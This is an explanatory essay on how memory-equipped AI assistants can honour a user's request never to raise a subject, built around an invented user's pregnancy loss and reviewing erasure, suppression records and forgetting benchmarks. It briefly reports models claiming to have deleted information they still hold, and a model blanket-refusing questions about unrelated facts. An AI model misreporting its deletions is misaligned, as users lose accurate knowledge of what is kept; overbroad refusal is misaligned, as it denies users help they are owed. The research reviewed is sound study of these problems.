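# Suppression records and erasure: how an assistant can avoid a subject the user wants gone

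## What a user asks for with "never raise this again"

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can carry information about a person from one conversation into the next. This memory lets an assistant pick up an unfinished project or allow for an allergy. It also lets the assistant return to a subject the person would rather leave alone, and people then tell it to stop. A boundary is a user's standing instruction that an assistant should not raise a given subject. Boundaries are harder to carry out than to state, because the user may want the information deleted or only left unmentioned, and an assistant that has deleted everything may have no way to recognise the subject if it comes up again.

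Nora, an invented user, tells her assistant in March that she is pregnant and due in October. Over the next few weeks she asks it about food, names and parental leave, and she connects her email account, which contains letters from the clinic. In May she loses the pregnancy. She tells the assistant, gets its help writing a message to her manager, and then types, "Never bring this up again."

Her situation is common. Golpayegani (2021), in *Pregnancy loss and unethical algorithms*, reports that one in four pregnancies ends in loss, and describes advertising systems that identify pregnant women from their early searches and keep showing them baby products after the loss. Assistants have begun to cause similar incidents. An Axios reporter asked for a portrait based on what ChatGPT remembered and got one with a wedding ring, though the marriage was over (*ChatGPT keeps having more memories of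 you*, 2025). A man named Del Rosario told the Wall Street Journal that ChatGPT "wouldn't let go of" his divorce, according to Futurism's *Mirror Mirror*.

Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, collected 179 incidents from 146 people who had told an AI something and later wanted it forgotten, and sorted the information into 15 categories. Nora's would fall into at least four of them: health, intimate and reproductive matters, emotionally vulnerable disclosures, and adverse life events. (The survey admitted only people who had already had such an experience, so it gives no idea how frequent the wish is.)

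### How an assistant comes to remember

A language model does not store a conversation by itself. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) explains that a user's messages do not change the model's parameters during a chat. Separate software stores the messages and later puts some of them, or notes made from them, into the context, the text the model receives when it writes a reply.

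The software stores the chats, then extracts details from them or summarises them. A saved memory is a detail about the user that an assistant stores separately from the chat in which it appeared. Users mostly do not ask for these. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) reproduces a case in which the remark "I prefer work life balance" was enough for ChatGPT to save a line to that effect. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) sorted 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory by trigger and found that direct commands from users accounted for 4.64% and automatic extraction for the rest. So a line such as "User is pregnant, due in October" could exist without Nora having asked for it. Newer versions also combine information from different chats. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* describes a background process, which OpenAI calls dreaming, that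 does this and writes a summary the user can read.

Designs differ in the third step, retrieval. *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (Willison, 2025), drawing on an investigation by Johann Rehberger, reported that ChatGPT inserted a detailed summary of past conversations into every new chat. Four months later, *Claude Memory* (Willison, 2025) reported that Claude started each chat blank and searched old ones only on demand. OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, states that ChatGPT looks for relevant context when this is likely to improve a response, rather than searching the user's history every time. The sources it lists include past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail. Google's *Building Personal Intelligence* similarly describes Gemini searching a user's recent emails for a hotel booking when the user asks about restaurants.

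Last, the retrieved items enter the context. For example, a template in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) has some instructions, then a list of memories labeled as the top 20 by similarity to the user's question. The instructions include a warning that most of the list will be off-topic, but the whole list is still in the model's context. If Nora asks about curtains for the spare room, the line about October may well be there.

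A remembered detail can resurface quite innocently. Willison asked ChatGPT to dress his dog in a pelican costume and got a picture that had, in the background, a "Half Moon Bay" sign he hadn't asked for. ChatGPT explained that he had previously mentioned being there.

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, compress all this into two equations. With words in place of their symbols, the equations are:

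$$\text{answer} = \text{MODEL}(\text{message},\ \text{recent turns},\ \text{RETRIEVE}(\text{memory}, \text{message}))$$

$$\text{new memory} = \text{WRITE}(\text{old memory},\ \text{recent turns},\ \text{message},\ \text{answer})$$

The recent turns come from the current chat, while the memory lasts from one chat to the next. RETRIEVE picks out whatever in memory seems relevant to the user's message, MODEL produces the answer, and WRITE updates the memory afterwards. The equations are useful because Nora's sentence could be about any of these parts.

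### Four requests in one sentence

Her words may contain up to four requests.

- *Delete what you hold.* This concerns the memory itself. The chats, the saved memory and the summary must all lose the pregnancy.
- *Do not mention it.* This concerns the wording of the answer and nothing else.
- *Do not let it shape your answers.* This concerns everything about the answer, including which books or hotels the assistant picks and how gently it writes. The surest way to comply is to stop RETRIEVE from passing the information on.
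- *Do not learn it again.* This concerns WRITE, from now on.

The first three requests resemble a distinction that Guo, He and Quan (2026) drew in *Before Bringing It Up* after interviewing 14 users of AI companions and virtual characters. A user may let an assistant keep a detail but not use it in a given situation, or may let the assistant use it there but not want it to do so openly. For any two of the four requests, an assistant can comply with one and break the other.

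| Request met | Request broken | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Do not mention | Delete | The assistant never speaks of the pregnancy. The chats from March stay in Nora's account, and her sister finds them while borrowing the laptop. |
| Do not shape answers | Delete | A filter strips the pregnancy out of everything the model receives, so no answer depends on it. The saved memory is still on the company's servers. |
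| Delete | Do not learn again | The software removes every copy. A week later the assistant reads a new letter from the clinic and saves the loss as a fresh fact. |
| Do not mention | Do not shape answers | The assistant never writes the word "pregnancy". When Nora wants something to read on holiday, it keeps recommending books on grief. |
| Do not mention | Do not learn again | In October Nora writes that today would have been the due date. The assistant replies kindly, never returns to the date, and saves it. |
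| Do not learn again | Do not shape answers | Nothing about the pregnancy enters memory after May. The old entry still steers hotel suggestions away from places with children. |

An assistant that writes "I have left your miscarriage out of account in choosing these films" may have ignored the miscarriage when choosing, but it still mentions it in the reply. Guo and colleagues recorded a similar case. In their test scenario, a user had slept badly before an exam, thought it had gone well and wanted to celebrate. One model suggested setting aside the exam, the sleeplessness and the worries about failing for the evening. Both judges preferred a reply that left the worries out, though the judges were language models and no users rated the replies.

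If the software has removed the information from every place it could retrieve it, the information cannot shape an answer until some source supplies it again. (Training complicates this, because OpenAI may use chats on personal accounts to improve its models if the user leaves that setting on.) In this sense, deletion is the strongest of the four requests, but it does not stop the assistant from raising the subject later. An assistant with no trace of Nora's pregnancy might ask her, while helping with financial planning, whether she expects to have children soon.

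Guo and colleagues hold that a ban on mentioning a subject does not permit using it covertly, and their procedure for assistants also forbids getting round the ban with hints or metaphor. On that reading, the grief books break both requests, because a list of titles on bereavement points to the subject about as plainly as the word would. The hotels are different because Nora cannot see that influence at all. She might even welcome it, just as she might be glad if the assistant left baby showers out of a list of party ideas without saying why. "Do not mention it, but bear it in mind" is a coherent wish. Some of the companion users valued this sort of unannounced consideration in other matters, but Nora's five words do not settle whether she wants it here.

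Researchers who build tests for memory systems face the same ambiguity. *Memory Tax* (2026) reproduces two test items in which a user asks an assistant to forget something. In the first, the user says "Please forget that I enjoy watching science documentaries" and later asks for science-themed films or series for a long flight. The answer marked as correct is a series that has nothing to do with science. In the second, the user asks the assistant to forget that they collect antique maps and later asks where to hunt for vintage prints. The correct answer is a general suggestion that anyone might get. The second item treats "forget" as deletion, while the first treats it as a boundary so strict that it overrides what the user has just asked for. The memory system MAGMA did well on the first item because it had turned the request into a negative preference, that the user does not want science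 documentaries recommended. On the second, it rewrote the request into stored facts that restated the detail the user had retracted.

"Do not learn it again" has received less attention, and some of the work on forgetting conflicts with it. Xie and colleagues require that an assistant still be able to learn similar facts after a deletion, which they test by having the user state a new value of the same type. That is sensible for a changed address. But if Nora says the next year that she is pregnant again, their standard would have the assistant save it, and it is not obvious whether her sentence in May forbids this. FENCE, a system built by Xu and colleagues, comes closer to the fourth request. Users choose categories in advance, and the software checks each message against them. By default, it saves nothing to lasting memory from a conversation that touches a protected category, though the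 model can still use the conversation for its current reply. In terms of the equations, FENCE blocks WRITE. Users have to use the ordinary memory controls to deal with anything the assistant saved before they set the rule.

### Erasure, suppression and the suppression record

Erasure means removing information from every place where the system could still retrieve it. Suppression means keeping some information but preventing a particular use of it, such as mentioning it. "Delete what you hold" is a request for erasure. Suppression is enough if Nora wants only silence, or if she also wants answers that don't take the loss into account. OpenAI offers a suppression control labeled "Don't mention this again", which it says leaves the original source in place.

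A suppression record is whatever a system keeps to recognise what it must avoid. It can be much smaller than the information behind it. Nora's chats about the pregnancy might run to a hundred messages, while the record might be one line, or might not be readable text at all. It is debatable whether the assistant needs such a record to spot the subject in the next clinic letter. If it does, "Do not learn it again" counts as suppression.

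Records of this kind already exist. *Reglos* (2026) describes a memory agent and prints the policy that its model receives along with the recalled memories. Under the policy, the model must never rely on anything the user asked to forget, which is "listed below", and must prefer a more generic reply over one built around such a detail. A user who tells this agent to "forget it" therefore gets suppression, because the item is added to a list that the model receives in its context. This may serve the user well, but it falls short of what most people would understand by forgetting. A user who wanted the information off the record, the first reason for deletion that Ohrimenko gives, has not got what they asked for.

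### Raising the subject and answering about it

Nora told the assistant never to bring up the pregnancy. Suppose that in November she registers with a new doctor and asks the assistant whether a miscarriage counts as a previous pregnancy on the form. An assistant that declines to discuss it has misread her, because she only asked it not to raise the subject itself.

Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* draws this line for sensitive data generally. Gemini aims to avoid proactive assumptions about a user's health, but will discuss the data if the user asks. Guo and colleagues also say that an explicit answer is still necessary when a user asks what happened earlier. The rule can easily be written too broadly. Under one of the stricter prompts in *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark on when assistants should forget long-term memories, the model must never mention sensitive information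 such as health from memory. The prompt makes an exception for explicit requests in its rule on personalised replies, but not in its rule on sensitive information. A model that followed the rule on sensitive information to the letter would refuse to tell Nora the date of her own loss if she asked.

How much the assistant can tell Nora in November depends on whether it erased or suppressed the information in May. If it erased the information, it can explain how such forms usually work but cannot supply her dates. If it suppressed the information, it could supply them, but it would have to judge whether a question about a form invites that. Her question should not cancel her instruction. The companion users objected to being led back to a painful subject after they had tried to move on, so the cautious reading is that Nora has opened the subject only for this exchange and the instruction applies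 again in the next.

Some questions fall in between. In July Nora asks for a plan to get back to long-distance running. She has not raised the pregnancy, but a careful trainer would want to know about it. When permission is unclear, Guo and colleagues would have an assistant ask one question that is easy to decline and reveals nothing, but they rule out even such a question about a barred subject. The assistant could still include the ordinary advice that anyone who has recently been ill, had surgery or been pregnant should see a doctor before training hard. That advice mentions pregnancy, but it would be in any other runner's plan too, so it is hard to call it a breach of her request.

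## Erasure: removing a subject from an assistant's memory

If Nora's sentence in May was a request for deletion, someone or something has to find every record of her pregnancy. If her assistant is ChatGPT, by then those records include the March chats, a saved memory drawn from them, the summary that the background process writes, and the clinic's letters in her mailbox. If even one record survives, the assistant can retrieve the subject again.

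Researchers sometimes use "forgetting" to mean something looser than erasure. *FSFM* (Gu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) lowers a memory's chance of retrieval as $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $t$ is the time since the memory was last reinforced, and prunes memories that score low. Frequent use raises a memory's score, so a subject that the assistant keeps mentioning would tend to survive. The paper treats deletion at a user's request separately, as a case that needs immediate and certain removal.

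### Deleting a subject from ChatGPT

According to OpenAI, a user who wants to remove something ChatGPT saved as a memory must delete the saved memory and the chat where they first shared the information, then remove it from any other source in which it appears. When OpenAI announced the memory feature, it warned that deleting a chat does not erase the memories made from it. Deleting a saved memory also leaves every mention of the information in past conversations. The table applies these steps to Nora, with details from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT*.

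| Place | What Nora has to do | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | Delete each one. Archiving only hides it. | The chat leaves her view at once. OpenAI schedules permanent deletion within 30 days, with exceptions. |
| Saved memories | Delete the entry separately. | OpenAI may keep logs of the deleted entry for up to 30 days, for safety and debugging. |
| Memory summary | Delete the item, or delete the whole summary and turn memory off. | The past chats, from which ChatGPT may create new memories if she turns memory on again. |
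| Uploaded files | Delete the file from the Library or the project that holds it. | Deleting the chat alone leaves a separately saved file in place. |
| Connected mail | Disconnect the account and delete the chats that used its content. | The clinic's letters, in the mailbox itself. |

A search index is another copy of the text, which software prepares in advance so that it can search quickly. OpenAI says that some of the apps people connect to ChatGPT allow their content to be indexed. In company workspaces, an administrator manages the indexed content, and deleting it is a separate action from deleting chats, files or memories. OpenAI also tells enterprise customers that its backups may keep a deleted Library file for up to 30 additional days.

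The exceptions for deleted chats are open-ended. OpenAI may keep a chat longer for security reasons or to meet legal obligations, such as a court order, and the 30-day limit does not apply to chats it has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the account. Some customised versions of ChatGPT also send data to outside services. Exame's *Chat temporário do ChatGPT* (2026) points out that the recipient's own privacy policy then applies, which may allow it to keep the data for more than 30 days.

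Nora has no complete list to work from, either. OpenAI describes the memory summary as a high-level view that may omit details, and the sources shown under a reply may not include everything that shaped it. To be thorough, she would have to search her history and reread enough of the March chats to decide which to delete. That is unpleasant for someone who has just asked not to hear about the subject again. Telling the assistant "Don't mention this again" would spare her the rereading, but it would only suppress the subject, not erase it.

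If the user misses a source, the erased information may return. This is called re-acquisition, and it can also happen through new input. For example, the assistant may recover the information from old chats if the user clears only the summary, or from a mailbox that is still connected after she deletes the chats.

### Clues that never state the fact

Suppose Nora deletes every message that mentions the pregnancy. In March she also asked which cheeses were safe, how parental leave works and which first names go with her surname. Those messages may never have used the word "pregnancy", but anyone who reads them together can guess that she was pregnant.

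Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCut*, built a test around this problem. They placed 456 invented secrets in 15 long conversations, which averaged 2,893 turns each. For every secret they marked the disclosure $D$, meaning the turns that state it outright, and about eight further turns of evidence that support it without stating it. They also listed the sufficient sets, which are the smallest combinations of evidence from which the secret follows. Deleting a set of turns $X$ makes the assistant forget the secret if

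$$D \subseteq X \quad \text{and} \quad X \cap S \neq \emptyset \ \text{ for every sufficient set } S.$$

The deletion must remove every outright statement and at least one turn from each combination of clues. Suppose Nora's questions about cheese and leave together reveal her secret, and so do her questions about names and leave. Deleting the question about leave breaks both combinations, so the other two questions can stay. The secrets in MemCut had 15.7 sufficient sets on average, but deleting three well-chosen evidence turns was usually enough to break them all, and deleting five was always enough.

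Zhang and colleagues then measured how often a language model could still answer a multiple-choice question about the secret. They gave the model either what the memory system retrieved for the question or every item from the disclosure or the evidence that survived deletion. They first deleted only the disclosure and anything derived from it. In a system that stores and searches single turns, accuracy with the retrieved items fell from 91–95% to 57–60%, depending on the language model. Accuracy with all the surviving items was still 96–99%, so the deletion had mostly made the secret harder to find.

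A more ambitious clean-up did better, but the reader could still recover between 39% and 76% of the secrets across five memory designs and four models. The software searched the memory with the user's request, took the twenty best matches, and had a language model choose ten to delete. Ten deletions would have covered all the evidence for any secret, but the search missed about half of the evidence. One user, for example, asked the assistant to forget that their company had hired a firm owned by the finance chief's wife. The clues were a contract, an ownership record and some remarks about a couple, which shared names with the request but little of its wording. On a subset of 144 secrets, deleting all twenty matches instead of ten lowered the share of secrets recovered by at most 6.5 percentage points, while choosing the ten from sixty matches lowered it by 12.5 to 23.9 points.

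Zhang and colleagues planted the clues so that each secret would follow from them, so their figures don't measure how often real conversations contain such clues. They also tested simple procedures assembled from existing parts rather than software designed for erasure. Still, Nora's conversations could easily contain such clues, since a pregnancy raises many practical questions. What her assistant has to delete depends on how erasure is defined. If "could still retrieve" covers what a model could work out, the assistant has to delete some harmless messages about food or work. If it covers only explicit statements, the assistant may infer the pregnancy again the next time those messages enter its context.

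### Asking for it in words

Nora typed a sentence instead of opening any settings, and few tests have examined what memory systems do with such a sentence. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) compares four recent memory benchmarks, only one of which covers forgetting.

Some of the newer tests cover a neighbouring problem. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, introduced Memora, which simulates ten users over weeks or months as they add, change and withdraw information. Language models judge whether an answer includes what is currently valid and leaves out what is not. The score for an answer is

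$$\text{FAMA} = \max\bigl(0,\ \text{MPA} - \lambda(1 - \text{FAA})\bigr), \qquad \lambda = \frac{N_{\text{forget}}}{N_{\text{presence}} + N_{\text{forget}}}.$$

MPA is the share of required items that the answer includes, and FAA is the share of outdated or deleted items that it correctly omits. The two $N$s are the numbers of items of each kind. If a question has three items to include and one to leave out, an answer that contains all four scores $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$. That penalty seems fair for recommending a director the user no longer likes, but light for mentioning a miscarriage. The four language models and six memory systems that Uddin and colleagues tested often reused invalid memories.

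According to Xie and colleagues, Memora's users mostly make information obsolete during conversation rather than explicitly asking the assistant to forget it. They also describe ICF-Bench, which tests whether a model can disregard distracting information within a single session. The strongest models leak a substantial fraction of this information. ICF-Bench measures suppression because the information stays in the context throughout.

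BEMULA, the benchmark that Xie and colleagues released in October 2026, covers explicit requests to forget something. It has 50 simulated dialogues between a user and an assistant, ranging from about 100 to 3,500 turns, and 135 requests of six types. Some requests are blunt, and others only imply that the assistant should no longer keep the information.

| What the user wants gone | Requests | Example |
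|---|---|---|
| One fact | 32 | A routine physical examination in December 2024 |
| Several facts together | 23 | A plan to study critical care nursing, and a cycling route |
| A whole category | 26 | All financial information |
| An inference | 13 | How long the user has lived in their home, which they never stated |
| A period of time | 20 | Everything around June 2024 |
| An old value, with a replacement | 21 | A taste for Thai, Mexican and vegetarian restaurants, which is now for Italian |

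A system that never stored a fact would look as if it had forgotten it perfectly. To catch this, Xie and colleagues made a control version of every dialogue. They replaced each request, and the assistant's confirmation, with small talk of similar length and left every other turn the same. The memory system processes both versions separately and then answers questions in a fresh session. For instance, the user asks in which field they plan to continue their education. After the control dialogue the right answer is critical care nursing. After the dialogue with the request, the system should report that it does not have the information. It earns credit for forgetting only if it also gave the right answer after the control dialogue. (Replacements are an exception, since there the system has to give the new value.)

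There are 1,742 questions in all. Of these, 224 check that the system stored the facts in the control version, and another 224 use the same wording to check that it forgot them. A further 150 concern facts that the user never asked it to forget, and 114 test whether it can still learn new information of a similar kind. The remaining 1,030 try to draw out the forgotten facts by less direct means. The overall score combines four percentages:

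$$\text{Score} = \sqrt{\text{forgetting} \times \text{resistance to extraction}} \times \sqrt{\text{preservation} \times \text{relearning}}.$$

A zero in any of the four makes the whole score zero, so a system gains nothing by wiping its entire memory.

Xie and colleagues also report a stricter figure, the share of requests for which a system correctly answers every question about the request and every question about the unrelated facts in that dialogue. No system did this for more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%), and most did it for none.

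That figure needs careful reading because a request about a single fact can involve eleven questions, and one wrong answer fails it. A system that answered nine in ten questions correctly, with random errors, would pass only about 31% of such requests. The separate measures show more clearly what went wrong. The table gives them as percentages for two memory systems, Mem0 and LangMem, and for a model that received the whole transcript in its context.

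| System | Language model | Stored the facts | Forgot on request | Kept unrelated facts | Requests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | GPT-5.6-Luna | 89.7 | 8.5 | 80.0 | 0.0 |
| Mem0 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 87.9 | 17.0 | 86.7 | 0.0 |
| LangMem | GPT-5.6-Luna | 50.4 | 37.9 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| LangMem | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.0 | 40.6 | 74.0 | 1.5 |
| Whole transcript | GPT-5.6-Luna | 84.4 | 26.8 | 73.3 | 0.0 |
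| Whole transcript | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.0 | 53.6 | 46.0 | 0.7 |

Mem0 kept nearly everything, including what the user wanted gone, and its failed answers usually repeated the fact word for word. LangMem, running on GPT-5.6-Luna, forgot far more often but could answer only a fifth of the questions about unrelated facts. It deleted one user's street address, which no request had mentioned. Some of that poor result must have another cause, because BEMULA counts an unrelated fact as kept only if the system could also recall it in the control version, and LangMem recalled only half of the target facts there. With DeepSeek's model, LangMem stored much more and lost much less.

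The type of request mattered too. With the two stronger language models, every system gave the new value for at least 61.9% of replacements, although less direct questions usually revealed the old value. Requests to forget a whole category or period of time were hardest, and only LangMem and the whole-transcript model ever got above 30% on either. Nora's request is closest to those, because "this" covers a due date, clinic visits, a leave plan and a loss, spread over two months.

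### Why requests never reach the store

In BEMULA, the erasure request arrives as an ordinary message. The testers never call a delete function, so a memory system has to recognize the message as an instruction and change its stored data. Most of the systems have no way to do this. One saves the request alongside everything else. SimpleMem compresses each stretch of dialogue into notes once and never edits them. LightMem updates and merges its notes only while offline, so it cannot act on the request during the conversation. A-MEM can rewrite an old note when a related message arrives, but it cannot delete one. Rewriting was still enough for it to score 33.0% on the forgetting measure with GPT-5.6-Luna, higher than every other memory system except LangMem.

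Mem0 compares each new message with similar memories and decides whether to add, update or delete a memory. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (Yang, 2026) describes its deletion as an overwrite triggered by a contradiction, rather than a command the user can give. This would explain the low score, because "please forget my address" doesn't contradict a stored address the way "I've moved to Leeds" does.

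LangMem was the only system tested that could remove entries during a conversation. This feature is off by default, but Xie and colleagues turned it on. Even then, LangMem could remove only notes it had retrieved while processing the current messages, so any note it failed to retrieve stayed in memory. The problem got worse as the memory grew. With GPT-5.6-Luna, LangMem's forgetting score dropped from 66.7% on the ten shortest dialogues to 21.9% on the ten longest.

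The whole-transcript model had the highest forgetting score in the test, 53.6%, but it erased nothing. Both the fact and the request to forget it were in its context, so it could only follow the instruction, which is suppression by the definitions used here. The suppression was clumsy, because the model often declined to answer anything at all. In 66 of its 81 failures on unrelated facts, it made a blanket statement that it did not have the information.

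Yang's own test, ForgetEval, sends deletion and replacement commands directly to the memory software, then checks whether the old text appears among the top ten search results. On 1,000 cases generated from templates, Mem0 passed 88.8%, and a plain store from the LangGraph toolkit passed 99.5%. The cases are too different from BEMULA's for a close comparison, but the large gap from Mem0's 8.5% there suggests that much of the trouble is in turning the user's sentence into a delete command. Mem0 still did badly on commands to delete whatever matched an identifier and on commands to forget everything about a particular person or thing, which is roughly what Nora wants.

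Two simple stores passed about 63% of 385 harder cases, and more than 91% when Yang had a language model read each command and decide which entries it covered. Pass rates were lower on 77 cases from outside contributors, ranging from 28% to 51%. Yang works at DeepLethe, and one of the two stores is called Lethe, so the outside cases deserve some weight. ForgetEval examines only search results, so a store would pass even if it hid an entry from search but left it on the disk.

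### What BEMULA leaves untested

BEMULA's dialogues are synthetic and come from a single generation process, so real users may phrase their requests in ways it does not cover. A language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, graded every answer. It agreed with a human annotator on 98 of 100 sampled items, but it also powered some of the systems under test. The results are for research and developer systems and may not hold for ChatGPT, where users can ask the assistant to forget a saved memory or delete it themselves. BEMULA also covers only conversational memory. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant that uses tools can leave the same facts in caches, logs and outside services.

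For Nora, the largest gap in BEMULA is that its relearning questions introduce a new value, such as a different graduate programme, but never repeat the forgotten fact. A system could pass every question and still save the miscarriage again from the clinic's next letter.

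## Does avoiding a subject require a record of it?

Suppose Nora's assistant erases all its records of her pregnancy in May, including her request to avoid the subject. In June, the clinic writes to offer her a follow-up appointment. The assistant reads the message and asks whether she would like help preparing for the appointment. This breaks her boundary, but the assistant could hardly have avoided it because it no longer had any record of her request.

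Cases like this suggest an argument that lasting avoidance needs a record:

1. The promise covers future conversations.
2. The subject can return after erasure.
3. Nothing else would lead the system to avoid the subject.
4. To avoid the subject, the system has to recognise it.
5. To recognise it, the system needs stored information that tells it apart from other subjects.

Therefore the system must keep some suppression record for as long as the promise lasts.

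This conclusion leaves open who keeps the record and whether anyone can read it. Marketing companies similarly keep an address so that they know not to write to it.

If Nora wanted the assistant to avoid the subject only for the rest of the conversation, it would need no separate record, because her message would already be in the context. But she said "never", so the promise has to cover future conversations too, and an assistant with no record would be relying on luck. Suppose, for illustration, that it has a 1% chance of touching on the subject in any one conversation. The chance of at least one slip in $n$ conversations is then $1 - 0.99^n$, which is 63% after 100 conversations and 87% after 200.

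Someone who wants to forget a subject may still need a record of it. In January 1802 Immanuel Kant dismissed Martin Lampe, his servant of nearly forty years. The friend who then managed Kant's affairs and arranged the dismissal reports that Kant wrote in his notebook that the name Lampe "must now be completely forgotten". The friend put this down to the weakness of old age, since people usually write down what they do not want to forget. But Kant's memory was failing, so he may have needed the note, even though he would see Lampe's name whenever he opened the notebook. The friend also describes a precaution that did not depend on Kant's memory. Lampe's pension would stop if he, or anyone he sent, ever troubled Kant again.

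### How an erased subject comes back

An assistant can re-acquire deleted information from an old copy that the deletion missed. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) reports that the usual ways of forgetting leave such copies behind. Sometimes the deletion itself creates the copy. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) reports that when Mem0 deletes a memory, it writes the old text into a history table.

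In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) tested whether deleted information could be recovered from a leftover summary. They put a made-up secret code into an assistant's memory, had the software write a summary, and then deleted the original record but not the summary. When asked one direct question, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, revealed the code in 68% of 200 cases. A matched assistant that went through the same steps without ever receiving the code revealed it in none. When the memory had no summary, deleting the original record alone reduced recovery to zero.

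The summary in this test was the old records joined together, so the model had the code in front of it. The 68% therefore doesn't show how often a real assistant's summaries preserve such details. The follow-up matters more for Nora because it shows how a leftover detail can be saved as a new memory. Saleh and colleagues took 76 cases in which Qwen had recovered the code and asked for it again in a new session. Qwen gave the code 64 times when the software had saved nothing in between, and all 76 times when it had saved the recovered code. With two other models, saving changed the rate by between −5 and +7 percentage points, so the effect is not general.

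Ameur and colleagues encrypt each memory with a key computed from the keys of everything in the model's context when it wrote that memory. Destroying one message's key makes every summary or fact written with that message in context unreadable, even in backups. In their largest test, an attacker with all the files and the current keys recovered 70 of 71 forgotten secrets after ordinary deletion, but none under this scheme.

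The cost is that a lot of innocent memory goes too. If a user forgets a share $p$ of all turns, a note written from $f$ turns survives with probability of about

$$(1-p)^f.$$

If $p$ is 1%, this predicts that about 4% of notes written from four turns and 63% of notes written from a hundred turns will be lost. Ameur and colleagues measured losses of 3.8% for notes from four-turn windows and 73.0% for summaries of whole sessions, which typically drew on more than a hundred turns. The software can rewrite the lost notes from whatever remains, but it has to call the model each time.

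Even so, Ameur and colleagues say that erased information can return in three ways that no storage scheme can prevent: from what the model learned in training, from another source, and from copies that left the system before the request. The clinic's June letter is an example of the second. It reaches the assistant as a new item with a new key, and nothing connects it to the key that the software destroyed in May.

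Current memory systems would probably store the letter. The standard used by Xie and colleagues requires a system to keep learning new facts similar to those it was asked to forget, and every system they tested learned at least 71.1% of these new facts.

### Deletion markers in databases

Apache Cassandra, a distributed database, keeps copies of the same data on several machines, called nodes, in case one fails. This complicates deletion. The *Tombstones* page of its documentation gives an example in which three nodes hold a value A and one is down when A is deleted.

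| Moment | If nodes just remove A | If nodes add a marker |
|---|---|---|
| Before the deletion | A / A / A | A / A / A |
| After the deletion, with the third node down | empty / empty / A | A + marker / A + marker / A |
| After the third node returns and a repair runs | A / A / A | A + marker / A + marker / A + marker |

If the two working nodes simply remove A, they can't distinguish a value they deleted from one they never received. When the third node comes back, its copy looks like new data and spreads to the others. Cassandra's developers call such a value a zombie. To prevent this, Cassandra writes a time-stamped marker, called a tombstone, and queries ignore any version of the value older than the marker. The repair then copies the marker to the third node instead of copying A back to the other two. So at first Cassandra suppresses A, which may still be on the disk.

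Tombstones take up space, so Cassandra doesn't keep them forever. By default, it keeps them for 864,000 seconds (ten days) to give a failed node time to recover and receive the marker. After that, routine clean-up can remove the tombstone, and with it the last record of the deletion. If a node is down for longer than ten days, its old copy can spread again. According to DataStax's *How is data deleted?*, administrators can set the period to zero on a single-node cluster. This is consistent with the argument, because the value could not return from another node.

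A boundary is harder to enforce than a deletion in Cassandra. The database has a known set of nodes and can send each one a tombstone. Nobody can send one to Nora's clinic, her sister and every shop that once sold her maternity clothes, and there is no date by which they will all have stopped writing to her. Cassandra also replaces the tombstone if someone writes a new value during the ten days. That works for a changed address, but in Nora's case it would let a new letter bring back the subject she wants gone. A tombstone also marks a particular row or column. The clinic's letter shares no identifier with the old saved memory, so the assistant would have to recognise the subject from what the letter says.

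Some memory software for assistants has borrowed the term "tombstone". In *Reglos*, the tombstone is the user's request to forget, which stays after the facts it covers have expired. An earlier version of the agent stored "please forget that I take sertraline" as a memory to emphasise, because its instructions led it to treat the sentence as a request to remember. That version got none of the nine test questions right where the correct choice was a generic reply. With tombstones and a rule against relying on anything in them, the agent got eight of the nine right, and 12 of 14 on a separate set.

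These are a company's tests of its own system. The agent also keeps the expired facts in a permanent record, so the results show that a marker helps a system that has erased nothing, but not whether a system that had erased everything would need one. An audit covered in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to answering this. It found no leakage either after a full purge or after replacing records with tombstones. But according to the survey, the audit did not test for recurrence over time, which is where the two methods ought to differ.

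### When nothing can come back

The premise that the subject can return is false for some assistants. If an assistant keeps nothing between chats and has no access to mail or files, it can't get Nora's information again unless she types it. She could get close to this with her own assistant by deleting everything, turning memory off and disconnecting her mailbox. But she shouldn't rely on the assistant's report that it has forgotten, because Ohrimenko found that current models fail to delete information even when they report having done so.

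After complete erasure of her information, an assistant could still ask her whether she plans to have children. The matched assistants in the test by Saleh and colleagues never produced a code that nobody had given them, because a random code is almost impossible to guess. But any model has learned from its training data that people have children.

### Silence for everyone, and lists of approved subjects

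An assistant could also keep its promise to Nora without any trace of it. Suppose the provider has a rule that the assistant never raises health, bereavement or family planning with a user who hasn't brought it up first. Gemini and Claude have defaults somewhat like this. Under such a rule, the premise that nothing else would lead the system to avoid the subject is false. The system still has to store the rule, but the rule is the same for every user and contains nothing about Nora. Someone who read her whole account would not learn from it that she had lost a pregnancy.

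How far this works depends on what the provider counts as sensitive. The 15 categories that Xu and colleagues derived from users' accounts include some that are not on the usual lists, such as negative self-image and tense relationships with people outside the family. A subject can also be only partly sensitive. In one of their examples, a user is happy for an assistant to remember that they work in tech, but not that they are looking for another job while still employed.

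The FENCE system starts with all 15 categories protected. A user who leaves the settings alone gets the protection without making a choice that could reveal something about her. If she switches off twelve categories and keeps three, her settings record what she minds. FENCE controls what enters memory, not what the assistant brings up, but a provider could apply the same kind of default to both.

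No general rule will cover everything a person might want to avoid. If Nora had already chosen the name Iris, a rule about pregnancy would not stop the assistant from offering "Iris" for a character in a story she is writing. Someone else might not want to hear about a particular city, or a dog that died. General silence would also deprive some people of warnings they want, such as when a new prescription clashes with an old one. The provider can make exceptions for safety, but each exception is another way for Nora's subject to come up.

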